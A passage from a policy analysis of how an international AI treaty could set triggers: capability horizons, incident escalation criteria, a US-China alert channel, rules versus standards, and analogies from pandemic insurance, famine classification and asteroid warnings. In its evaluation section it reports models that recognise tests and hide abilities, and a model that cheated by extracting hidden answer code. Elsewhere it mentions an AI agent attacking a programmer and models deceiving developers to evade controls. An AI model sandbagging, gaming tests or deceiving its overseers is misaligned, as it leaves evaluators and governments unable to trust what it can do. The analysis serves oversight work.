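States have little control over the doubling time but considerable control over the response time. If they had already hired the inspectors and passed the laws, and needed only three more months to respond, they could set the trigger in the example at about 560 hours. At the present rate, models would reach that level in about 16 months rather than immediately. Preparation lets states wait for much better evidence and set the trigger closer to the danger level, where it would affect fewer harmless models.

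L has to include the time states take to learn of the crossing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, often publishes much later, and skips some models. It also publishes horizons only for public models. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, L would rise from 24 to 27 months and the divisor from about 100 to about 180. The delay caused by measurement error can also be added to L. If the published horizon is too low by a factor of 2.3, states learn of the crossing about four months late.

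The rule also works for training compute. If the largest training runs double every six months, a two-year response requires a divisor of 16. But better algorithms may lower the danger level while states prepare. If the compute needed for the dangerous ability halved every year, the danger level would fall fourfold in those two years, and the divisor would become 64. The rule doesn't work for test scores capped at 100%, because a model that scores 60% cannot double its score.

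### If growth is not steady

The calculation assumes that the indicator keeps doubling at the same pace throughout the response. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, argued that the pace had roughly doubled but would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 2026. If the doubling time returned to seven months for the second year of a two-year response, the divisor would be about 33. If AI research by AI systems instead cut the doubling time to 1.8 months in the second year, the divisor would be about 1,000.

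A trigger set for steady growth would fail in the second case, when states would most need it. States could review D every few months and recalculate the trigger from a formula in the treaty. Or they could add a separate trigger for the pace itself, so that a sharp fall in the doubling time obliges them to meet even if no model has reached the agreed level.

Steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady growth in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where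 computers can check answers automatically. States worried about biological weapons would need a doubling time measured on biology tests, and it might be very different.

Naam objects more broadly that horizons on test tasks are a poor guide to real work. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he compared what their models do for employees with projections based on METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone forecasting when AI will automate research. It matters less for a trigger if states choose the danger level on the same scale as the tests. If a 1,000-hour horizon on test tasks corresponds to a few days of messy real work, the drafters should ask whether an AI that can do a few days of such work is dangerous, and raise the threshold if it isn't.

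### Who can run the tests

Besides developers, government institutes and private evaluators such as METR can test models, but so far they have mostly done so on terms the developers set. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The evaluation was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

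OpenAI gave METR deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

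METR's findings may still be right, but a foreign government deciding whether to accept inspection would want to see the evidence, or at least have experts it trusts review it. A treaty would have to name the testers, guarantee them enough time and a version of the model without guardrails, and let them report, without the developer's approval, whether the model passed the threshold. Confidential evidence could go to a small panel with members from rival states.

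### Why a low score proves little

A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested in a way that didn't bring it out. Testers might give the model poor tools or stop it too early, and a faulty task can make success impossible. METR runs practice tasks first and checks whether the model had enough room to work, but checking can't rule out that a more skilful user would do better. Users may also get better results from the same model months after the test by putting better software around it.

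The model's behaviour can also distort the result. Some models recognise tests and may hide what they can do, and some cheat. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as failures could hide real ability, since finding the hidden code takes skill, but counting them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done.

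A drafter can allow for this by treating a pass and a fail differently. A confirmed pass should meet the trigger straight away. A fail should hold only for a limited period, and only for the version and tools the testers examined. A developer that denies the testers proper access should not benefit from the lack of a result.

### Capability and risk

A capability is what a model can do if someone asks it to and nothing stops it. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, how it behaves when nobody directs it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model that can find flaws in a power station's software poses little danger if only the engineers who repair that software can use it. If the developer publishes it for anyone to download, the danger rises sharply even though the model's test score hasn't changed.

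Risk can also fall without any change in the score. A laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA makes it harder to misuse a model's knowledge of biology, and a software company that fixes flaws in its products leaves a hacking model with less to exploit. This is an argument against letting a capability score lead directly to restrictions or sanctions. The score is a better reason for inspection, because inspectors can find out who has access to the model, whether its safeguards work and whether anyone could steal it, none of which the score measures.

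## Using incidents and near misses as evidence

An incident can reveal things that a capability score doesn't measure, such as a weak safeguard or a use that nobody expected. Governments can also agree on an incident more easily, because it has already happened. A government will find it harder to doubt that a hospital's computers stopped working than an estimate of a model's time horizon.

A drawback of relying on incidents and near misses is that the evidence comes later. If the first evidence is the harm itself, states that need six months to respond won't have a response in place until six months after the harm.

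A near miss is an event that reveals a dangerous failure but causes little or no harm, as when a researcher finds an unprotected database before a thief does. A trigger that counts near misses can take effect earlier than one that counts only harmful incidents, but governments will argue more about how bad the outcome could have been.

### Eight questions about an incident

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for an incident trigger in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They reviewed AI laws and the incident rules of other fields, including health, finance and aviation, and reduced 27 possible criteria to eight. Assessors apply these in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries mobilise together, "alert" means they share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

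1. Was AI a cause? If it wasn't, assessors discard the incident. If the evidence is unclear, they keep the case provisionally and look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military AI, but the framework proposes no exclusions.
3. Does the incident require an immediate response? A short list of events, such as the theft of a dangerous model, leads straight to escalation.
4. Is it part of a pattern? Assessors add together the harm from recent incidents with the same root cause.
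5. How severe is the harm? They score each category, such as physical harm or financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 4 or 5 in any category means escalation.
6. Does the harm cross borders? They escalate if at least two jurisdictions have confirmed harm. They also escalate if the harm is still spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it. Other cross-border spread leads to an alert.
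7. Has the incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries, even though it has stopped spreading? If so, they escalate.
8. Was it a near miss? They issue an alert if the harm would have scored 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. They discard everything else.

Gomez and colleagues measure permanence with D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. Assessors estimate it separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the system and repairing society. If someone corrupts a model's training data and the developer can withdraw the model within an hour, D is close to 0 for stopping the harm. It may be close to 1 for repairing the system if retraining would cost more than anyone will pay. Assessors start with the worst value that the first reports allow and lower it as they learn more. This protects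 against dismissing a grave incident too early, but it will also produce false alarms, so D suits triggers for consultation better than triggers for sanctions.

The sixth criterion sets no minimum level of harm, so a faulty chatbot that cost one customer in France and another in Spain €20 each would count as an incident for escalation. A treaty would need to add a minimum. It would also need to attach a particular power to escalation, such as inspection, because the framework doesn't.

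### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on altered versions of them.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent | Escalate | Many small harms spreading across borders |
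| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot conversations contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm in many countries |
| An AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | The failure could recur elsewhere |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
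| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign using AI | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severe harm across borders |

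Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. Two of the incidents overlap because the planted disinformation was part of the wider Russian campaign. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role.

The framework fitted other cases badly. The military case was the most severe of the ten, but assessors discarded it under an exclusion that contradicts the wording of the second criterion. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such cases could at least go to another body. Assessors also discarded the ricin case, although uncertain cases should stay open under the first criterion. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" outcome. If police had confirmed that an AI model helped to make the ricin, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation.

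The paper gives conflicting accounts of the Grok images and the psychological harm. One passage says that neither reached level 4 in any category, while others say that the severity score identified the images or rate the psychological harm at level 4. The severity scale suits deaths and financial losses better than distress or humiliation, and it doesn't account for whether victims are children. If one team can't settle on a score, states with opposing interests will find it much harder to agree on one.

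Gomez and colleagues chose both the criteria and the incidents, and had no independent set of right answers to compare their results with. Their test is good for finding faults, but it can't establish how often the framework would be right about other incidents. They recommend further exercises with governments and developers.

They also identify four design patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents: some rules wait for confirmed harm, some judge each incident in isolation, some use legal terms that nobody can test quickly, and some assume a single event when the harm is continuous.

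### What existing laws count as serious

California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) set very different thresholds. SB 53 covers the most advanced AI models, the AI Act covers AI systems generally, and DORA covers computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms.

| Law | What counts | Related incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage; some incidents count after a single death or injury | The catastrophic figures apply to a single incident |
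| EU AI Act | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | No working method for combining them |
| DORA | Disruption of a critical service that passes several thresholds, such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, more than 24 hours, two or more EU states, or losses above €100,000 | Firms combine incidents with the same root cause over six months |

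The figure of 50 deaths is part of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, and harm from such a risk is only one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the law. Two other kinds require just one death or bodily injury, resulting from either the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

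Suppose an AI agent locks 120,000 bank customers in two EU countries out of their accounts for 30 hours. If the service is critical, this is a major incident under DORA, because it passes the thresholds for clients, duration and countries. It falls far short of SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. It is a "serious incident" under the AI Act only if the customers' losses amount to serious harm to property or the bank has breached their rights.

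DORA's thresholds are easy to apply because banks already count their customers and record how long a service is down. The AI Act's clause on fundamental rights is much harder to apply in an emergency, because lawyers could need months to identify the relevant legal duties and decide whether the developer broke them. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable signs that stand in for the legal terms.

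### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury. If a thief copies the weights in March and first uses the model to hurt someone in September, in another country, the theft doesn't qualify until September, even if the developer noticed it the day it happened. By then it is too late to contain the theft, and the developer may never learn of the injury or connect it to the stolen model.

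The third criterion avoids this problem. Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately in any of these cases:

- A model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help people do harm, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down its system.

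Incidents and near misses justify acting early when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report certain diseases regardless of the number of cases.

Developers will object that these conditions could cause false alarms. "Expert-level help" is a matter of judgement, and a model might give it to a safety tester who was never going to make a weapon. A developer might also lose contact with an AI agent for ten minutes because of a network fault. A treaty could exclude approved tests and give developers a short, fixed period to regain control. But it should keep the burden of proof on the developer, as the third condition does. Otherwise, a developer could wait to report a loss of control until someone else had proved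 it, and nobody outside the company would be able to start the investigation.

### Combining incidents and watching the rate

At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so judging each image alone would never lead to escalation. They would combine incidents that share a technical cause (such as the same model), a context (such as companion chatbots) or a capability (such as a tendency to flatter users in several models). The time limit for counting a related incident would be about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a context and 90 for a capability.

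These periods are short. If a fault in one model caused a small incident every 40 days, assessors would never combine the incidents. The Russian campaign exposed the same weakness, since investigators connected some of its incidents months or years later. The framework has no way to reopen a case after the period ends. A treaty could set a longer period, as DORA does, and allow assessors to reopen old cases when new evidence emerges.

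Continuous harm requires a different kind of trigger. Gomez and colleagues propose acting on an abnormal change, in the way that banks expect some fraud and react when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania, though the figure does not establish that ChatGPT caused these symptoms. A trigger based on the mere presence of such users would be met every week, and governments would soon ignore it. The parties could instead act if, for example, the share rose from 0.07% to 0.1% and stayed there for four weeks.

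Alarms based on incident rates need plenty of data. Suppose countries normally report four serious incidents a quarter, and the incidents are independent. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about 5% of quarters, so an alarm set at double the normal number would go off falsely about once every five years. If the normal number were 40, it would almost never double by chance. But a new reporting law could double the count without any change in the number of incidents, so the parties would have to reset the baseline whenever reporting rules changed.

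An alarm can miss steady growth in harm if its baseline is reset too often. If harm grew by 20% a year, an alarm set at 50% above the previous year's level would never go off, although harm would reach about two and a half times its original level in five years. The alarm should therefore also compare current harm with harm in a fixed starting year.

### Who knows, and why they may stay silent

For most types of AI incident, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it. A report can damage the developer's reputation and lead to lawsuits. If it could also lead to an inspection, the trigger would give the developer another reason to stay silent. Gomez and colleagues call this imbalance "detection asymmetry" and conclude that reporting should be mandatory.

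Even a developer willing to share information has only some of the evidence. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before setting the trigger. Moltbook, rather than any model developer, held the access logs for its exposed database. Spotting the same failure at several companies requires data from all of them. Three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered them. The public databases of AI incidents rely largely on English-language news reports, so they probably miss many incidents elsewhere.

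Before the school shooting in Canada, OpenAI had closed the shooter's account for violent activity, but the case didn't meet its internal threshold for alerting police. A law that requires companies to report "credible" threats changes little if each company decides what is credible. Outsiders also struggle to check what companies do report. In the hacking case, Anthropic developed the tool used in the attack, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify its central claims.

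A treaty should accept reports from several sources, including governments, security researchers and employees, and punish concealment more heavily than the incident. Aviation's no-blame principle is a useful precedent because it encourages people to report near misses so others can learn from them. Inspectors could limit their questions to the incident if the developer reported it promptly, and examine the whole company if the developer hid it.

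### The US-China notification plan

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that their countries notify each other of AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent's only threshold was that an incident "could threaten national security", and that he did not explain how the system would work. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

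The word "could" is valuable because it allows a warning before anyone confirms harm. The rest of the threshold is vague, and each government can decide for itself whether an incident meets it. National security also covers different harms from the laws on AI incidents. It would probably include an attack on a power grid but might leave out widespread psychological harm.

At their summit later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The day before that post, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further at the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for small agreements first, then ways for governments to verify each other's commitments,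 and then a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting.

By November, Bessent was describing a direct channel for "serious" incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Serious" is no more precise than "national security". On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent's account of that meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers military AI, chips and trade but doesn't mention the channel.

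The plan includes no verification or enforcement, which makes it easier to accept. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares it with the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the United States and China could use such a system without first trusting each other, and that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts early in a crisis.

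It is less certain whether either side will use the channel. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to them that the plan also lacks a role for companies. An American or Chinese developer will often know about an incident before its government does, so the channel can be no faster than developers' reports to their own governments.

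The two governments could make the plan more precise by requiring notice of certain events within a fixed time. Loss of control and AI help with biological weapons are good candidates, since both countries have reason to fear them. Theft of model weights would be much harder to include, because the United States might suspect China of the theft and would not want to reveal what it knew.

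## Choosing between vague and quantified wording

After choosing an indicator, drafters have to decide how precisely to word the trigger. A **quantified trigger** takes effect when the indicator passes a stated number, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A **vague trigger** uses general terms, such as "serious risk", and somebody has to judge whether events fit them. Domestic lawmakers face the same choice between what lawyers call rules, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed".

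### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of creating and using each kind of law. Lawmakers who write a rule settle its content before anyone acts. If they write a standard, they leave the people who must obey it and the judge who later applies it to work out much of its content. Rules therefore usually cost more to create and less to use than standards.

A rule is therefore more worthwhile the more often people use it. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 2 to apply, while a standard takes 10 to write and 12 to apply. The rule takes less total effort only if there are more than nine cases. A traffic court might hear nine cases in a morning, but an AI treaty might not face nine grave events in a decade. These events may also be unlike anything the drafters imagined, so the drafters could spend years negotiating a number that doesn't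 measure the danger that arises. On this reasoning, a treaty about rare and novel events should use vague wording.

Distrust between states is a reason to prefer precise wording. Domestic courts have the final say on what "reasonable" means, but rival governments often have no such court, and each will suspect the other of reading "serious" to suit itself. If the argument drags on for weeks while the danger grows, it might count as 100 units of effort and harm instead of 12. The rule then has the lower total after a single event (102 units against 110). These figures are invented, but they show why states that distrust each other should put more effort into precision beforehand, at least for dangers they can foresee.

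Kaplow also distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how complex that content is. The 10^25 threshold is a simple rule, while the European rules on computer failures at banks are complex, with separate limits for clients, hours, countries and losses. A standard can be complex too. If a treaty required governments to consider ten factors before calling a risk "serious", but didn't specify how to weigh them, it would look precise but mostly give governments more to argue about.

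### The cost of being wrong

Any trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm or miss a real danger. If states know roughly how much harm each mistake would do, they can work out how likely a danger must be to justify acting.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let F be the net cost of a false alarm, meaning what states lose by acting when there is no danger. Let M be the net cost of a missed danger, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented, minus what acting would have cost. The expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is pM. States should act when

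pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 10% if a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as harmful.

Suppose two states are negotiating a trigger for inspection. State A has several leading AI developers. It expects a needless inspection to cost it $100 million in delays and leaked secrets, and a missed danger to cost it $900 million. State B has no such developers. It would lose only $10 million on a needless inspection, mostly its share of the inspectors' pay, and $990 million on a missed danger.

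| | F | M | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at p = 5% | Expected cost of waiting at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | $100 million | $900 million | 10% | $95 million | $45 million |
| State B | $10 million | $990 million | 1% | $9.5 million | $49.5 million |

At a probability of 5%, A should wait and B should act, even if they agree completely about the evidence and neither is being unreasonable. A vague trigger would let both sign the treaty while A privately read "serious risk" as 10% and B read it as 1%, and they would discover the difference in the middle of an emergency. With a quantified trigger, they would have to argue about the threshold before signing.

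They can also narrow the gap by changing the inspection instead of negotiating over the number. If strict confidentiality rules cut A's loss from a needless inspection to $30 million, its threshold falls to about 3%. Under the same formula, mild steps need less proof than harsh ones because a false alarm does less harm.

The formula treats the decision as now or never, although waiting can be sensible if better evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. It also needs a probability, and nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe in a way that all governments would accept. A treaty would have to use an indicator such as a test result instead. States can agree on a number without agreeing on how much danger it implies. State A could accept a time horizon of 200 hours because it thinks a model that capable is quite dangerous, and State B because it fears even a small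 chance of disaster.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, when governments had struggled to raise money quickly. Part of it was an insurance scheme for the world's poorest countries. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an outbreak passed certain numbers. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, which an outbreak had to meet in full:

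- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- confirmed cases making up more than 20% of the total
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculation, needed two weeks of data to establish this, and its report came out on 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last of the money reached them by the end of September.

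The numbers determined whether the investors had to pay and how much. The contracts made all of a $150 million block and a sixth of a $275 million block available for coronaviruses, a total of $195.84 million. No government had to persuade another that the pandemic was bad enough to justify a payout. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, less than the scheme paid out.

It did worse as a response to a pandemic. The 12-week condition ruled out payment at the start, when money might have done most to contain the virus. The World Health Organization, which relies on judgement, had declared an international emergency on 30 January. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met all the conditions. By 24 April they had 35,195, according to Artemis, a news site on insurance investments, which thought the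 money might still arrive in time to make a significant contribution. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the scheme slow and late, though it was less late for the countries it insured than for the pandemic as a whole.

The insurance also paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. The facility did help there through a separate cash fund, which the steering body could spend at its own discretion. The steering body approved $61.4 million for two Congolese outbreaks, and the fund paid out within days of approval. Neither part of the facility could pay for preparation, or help a neighbouring country before the disease reached it. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

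### The famine thresholds

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of governments, UN agencies and charities that grades hunger from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). IPC (2024) classifies an area as being in famine when it passes three thresholds:

- 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day

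Surveyors often cannot count deaths during a war, so the IPC has a second route to a famine classification, called "reasonable evidence". Analysts need clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds and must reasonably judge that it has probably passed the third. A committee of independent experts reviews every suspected famine. The IPC leaves the formal declaration to governments and international agencies, and a classification doesn't oblige anyone to send food.

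Common numerical thresholds let analysts compare a camp in Sudan with a city in Gaza, and the word "famine" keeps its force because they use it rarely. By October 2024 the IPC had confirmed only four famines in 15 years. In August 2025 its committee found a fifth, in Gaza Governorate. *Famine is now occurring in northern Gaza* (2025), by FEWS NET, a famine early warning network that took part in the analysis, reported that 36% of the households surveyed there faced catastrophic hunger. Screeners measured the upper arms of more than 15,000 children and found malnutrition rates of 12.7% to 19.9%. The famine threshold for this method is 15%. Analysts inferred the death rate from the other evidence.

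The political dispute continued after the finding. COGAT (the Israeli body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accused the committee of misusing the 15% threshold. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). In nine surveys from the Middle East, the usual measure, weight for height, had given malnutrition rates about 1.9 times as high as arm measurements did. A rate of 30% by weight for height is therefore equivalent to about 16% by arm measurement, close to the threshold the committee used. But the committee also explained that a figure above 15% doesn't prove famine without other evidence, so critics could attack both the number and the committee's judgement.

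Missing data caused a different failure in North Gaza. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reported that 40% of households there were in the catastrophe phase, twice the threshold, and thought conditions were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse. But North Gaza received no famine classification because the analysts had too little evidence to classify malnutrition.

De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey argue in *Rethinking current famine classification* (*The Lancet*) that such a system encourages authorities to restrict access to data. They also object that the death threshold suits rural Africa better than a city. Before the war, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so deaths from hunger and disease would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough. Deaths are also a late sign of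 famine. In the occupied Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence three months before mortality rose. De Zwarte and colleagues would rather watch earlier signs, such as falling birth weights.

The IPC concedes that a response to a famine declaration will be late, because many people will already have died. By the error-cost formula, waiting for near certainty makes sense only if a false alarm does far more harm than a missed danger, and sending food to people who turn out to be very hungry but not in famine doesn't meet that condition. The IPC also publishes projections and warnings about lower phases so that donors can act sooner, but these don't oblige anyone to act, and neither does a famine declaration. International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* describes one such warning, of a growing risk of famine in parts of Sudan, where child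 malnutrition in two camps had already passed the famine threshold.

### The 1% rule for asteroids

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies around the world, issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and on 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. Two days later the network issued its first formal notification, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (IAWN, 2025), which put the chance at 1.3%. The UN's space office passed the notification on to national delegations.

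The notification also went to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where space agencies discuss how to deflect asteroids. Its steering committee met within days and decided it was too early to act, according to IAWN (2025). The warning network agreed to notify governments again if the probability passed 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground. This fits the error-cost formula, because planning for an evacuation costs far more than sending a letter and so needs better evidence.

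The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 23 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear the next day. A rise followed by a collapse is normal, because each observation shrinks the region where the asteroid might be in 2032. While Earth remains inside that region, it takes up a growing share of the space, so the probability rises until further observations place Earth outside the region and it drops to almost nothing. The network's astronomers had told colleagues on 4 February that the figure would probably fall below 0.1%.

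Governments and scientists had agreed on the warning threshold long before, so nobody at the network had to decide whether a 1.3% chance of an asteroid impact was worth frightening people about. Three centres calculated the probability and compared their results, which made it hard to accuse any one country of exaggerating. The rule also took little effort to maintain for an event that rarely happens. The last comparable threat was the asteroid Apophis, whose impact probability reached almost 3% in 2004, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026).

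The rule covers only impacts on Earth. For a time there was a chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, and the paper *2024 YR4* (2026) cites research finding that debris from such an impact could endanger Earth. New observations ruled out a lunar impact in March 2026, according to IAWN's web page *2024 YR4*. The 1% threshold also does not account for how long astronomers can keep watching. They expected to lose sight of the asteroid from April 2025 until 2028, and could have been left with a worrying probability and no way to refine it. IAWN therefore promised another notification if the probability was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

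AI treaty drafters should be careful about copying the success of asteroid thresholds, because an asteroid follows known physics and its path doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. AI developers can change their behavior to stay below a threshold, dispute findings through lawyers, and withhold evidence as trade secrets. A government may also gain from denying that a dangerous system exists.

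### Comparing the two forms

Quantified triggers are quick if the data already exist. The asteroid warning took two days because computers were continually recalculating the orbit, whereas the pandemic insurance needed weeks of case counts, and there were never enough data on famine in North Gaza. For AI, compute figures that developers must report before training could be almost as quick as the asteroid calculation. A death toll from AI misuse would be harder to establish, like the famine data. Judgement can be faster when the first evidence is patchy or takes an unexpected form, as the Congolese Ebola payments suggest, but only if the people judging want to act.

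Developers can also game numerical thresholds. A developer that wants to avoid a threshold of 10^25 FLOP can stop training at 9.9 × 10^24. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, and stopping just below a threshold is a form of compliance. This serves the treaty's purpose if the threshold measures the danger itself, but if it measures a proxy such as compute, the developer may avoid inspection with a model that is still dangerous.

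In Gaza, the famine committee saw a cycle in which restrictions on supplies raised malnutrition, the IPC issued an alert, more supplies entered, the figures moved away from the famine thresholds, and the restrictions returned after a few months. A trigger that resets as soon as the indicator improves can produce this pattern, whether or not anyone intends it. A treaty could keep inspectors in place for a year after the indicator falls back below the threshold. It could also treat missing data as a reason for inspection, so that a state gains nothing by hiding data.

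No one can avoid a vague trigger by staying just below a threshold, but governments can lobby whoever applies it. If an official has to declare that a company's model poses a "serious risk", the company's home government will quickly press that official not to. A number gives the official some protection, but it shifts the pressure to the people who draft the trigger and those who do the measuring. The dispute over arm measurements in Gaza was partly a dispute about the war itself, and a treaty trigger based on a time horizon would probably lead to arguments about which tasks to include.

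Fixed numbers go out of date as technology changes, and they can be wrong from the start for places or systems unlike the ones the drafters had in mind. Vague wording such as "serious risk" needs no such updating. But people get used to risks, so vague wording can weaken without anyone amending it. A government that would have called a model alarming in 2024 may think it ordinary in 2026 because ten companies now sell something similar.

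States can agree on vague wording more easily, largely because it lets them postpone deciding exactly what would trigger action. A treaty with a vague trigger may at least create the council, the budget and the habit of meeting, but governments may count the signature as progress and never settle what they meant. A numerical threshold takes longer to negotiate, especially when each state knows whether its own companies will be above or below it, but a state that has accepted one will find it harder to deny later that it agreed to act.

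Whether a vague or a quantified trigger seems more legitimate depends on what people already distrust. A number applies equally to friends and rivals, which is a strong advantage when the parties are the United States and China. But it can look arbitrary, because little changes between 14.9% and 15.1%, and equal treatment on paper may be unequal in practice, as the death thresholds for Gaza and Somalia show. People who apply a vague trigger can take account of such differences and explain their reasons, but their decision will seem legitimate only if the losing side thinks they were fair.

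### Hybrid triggers

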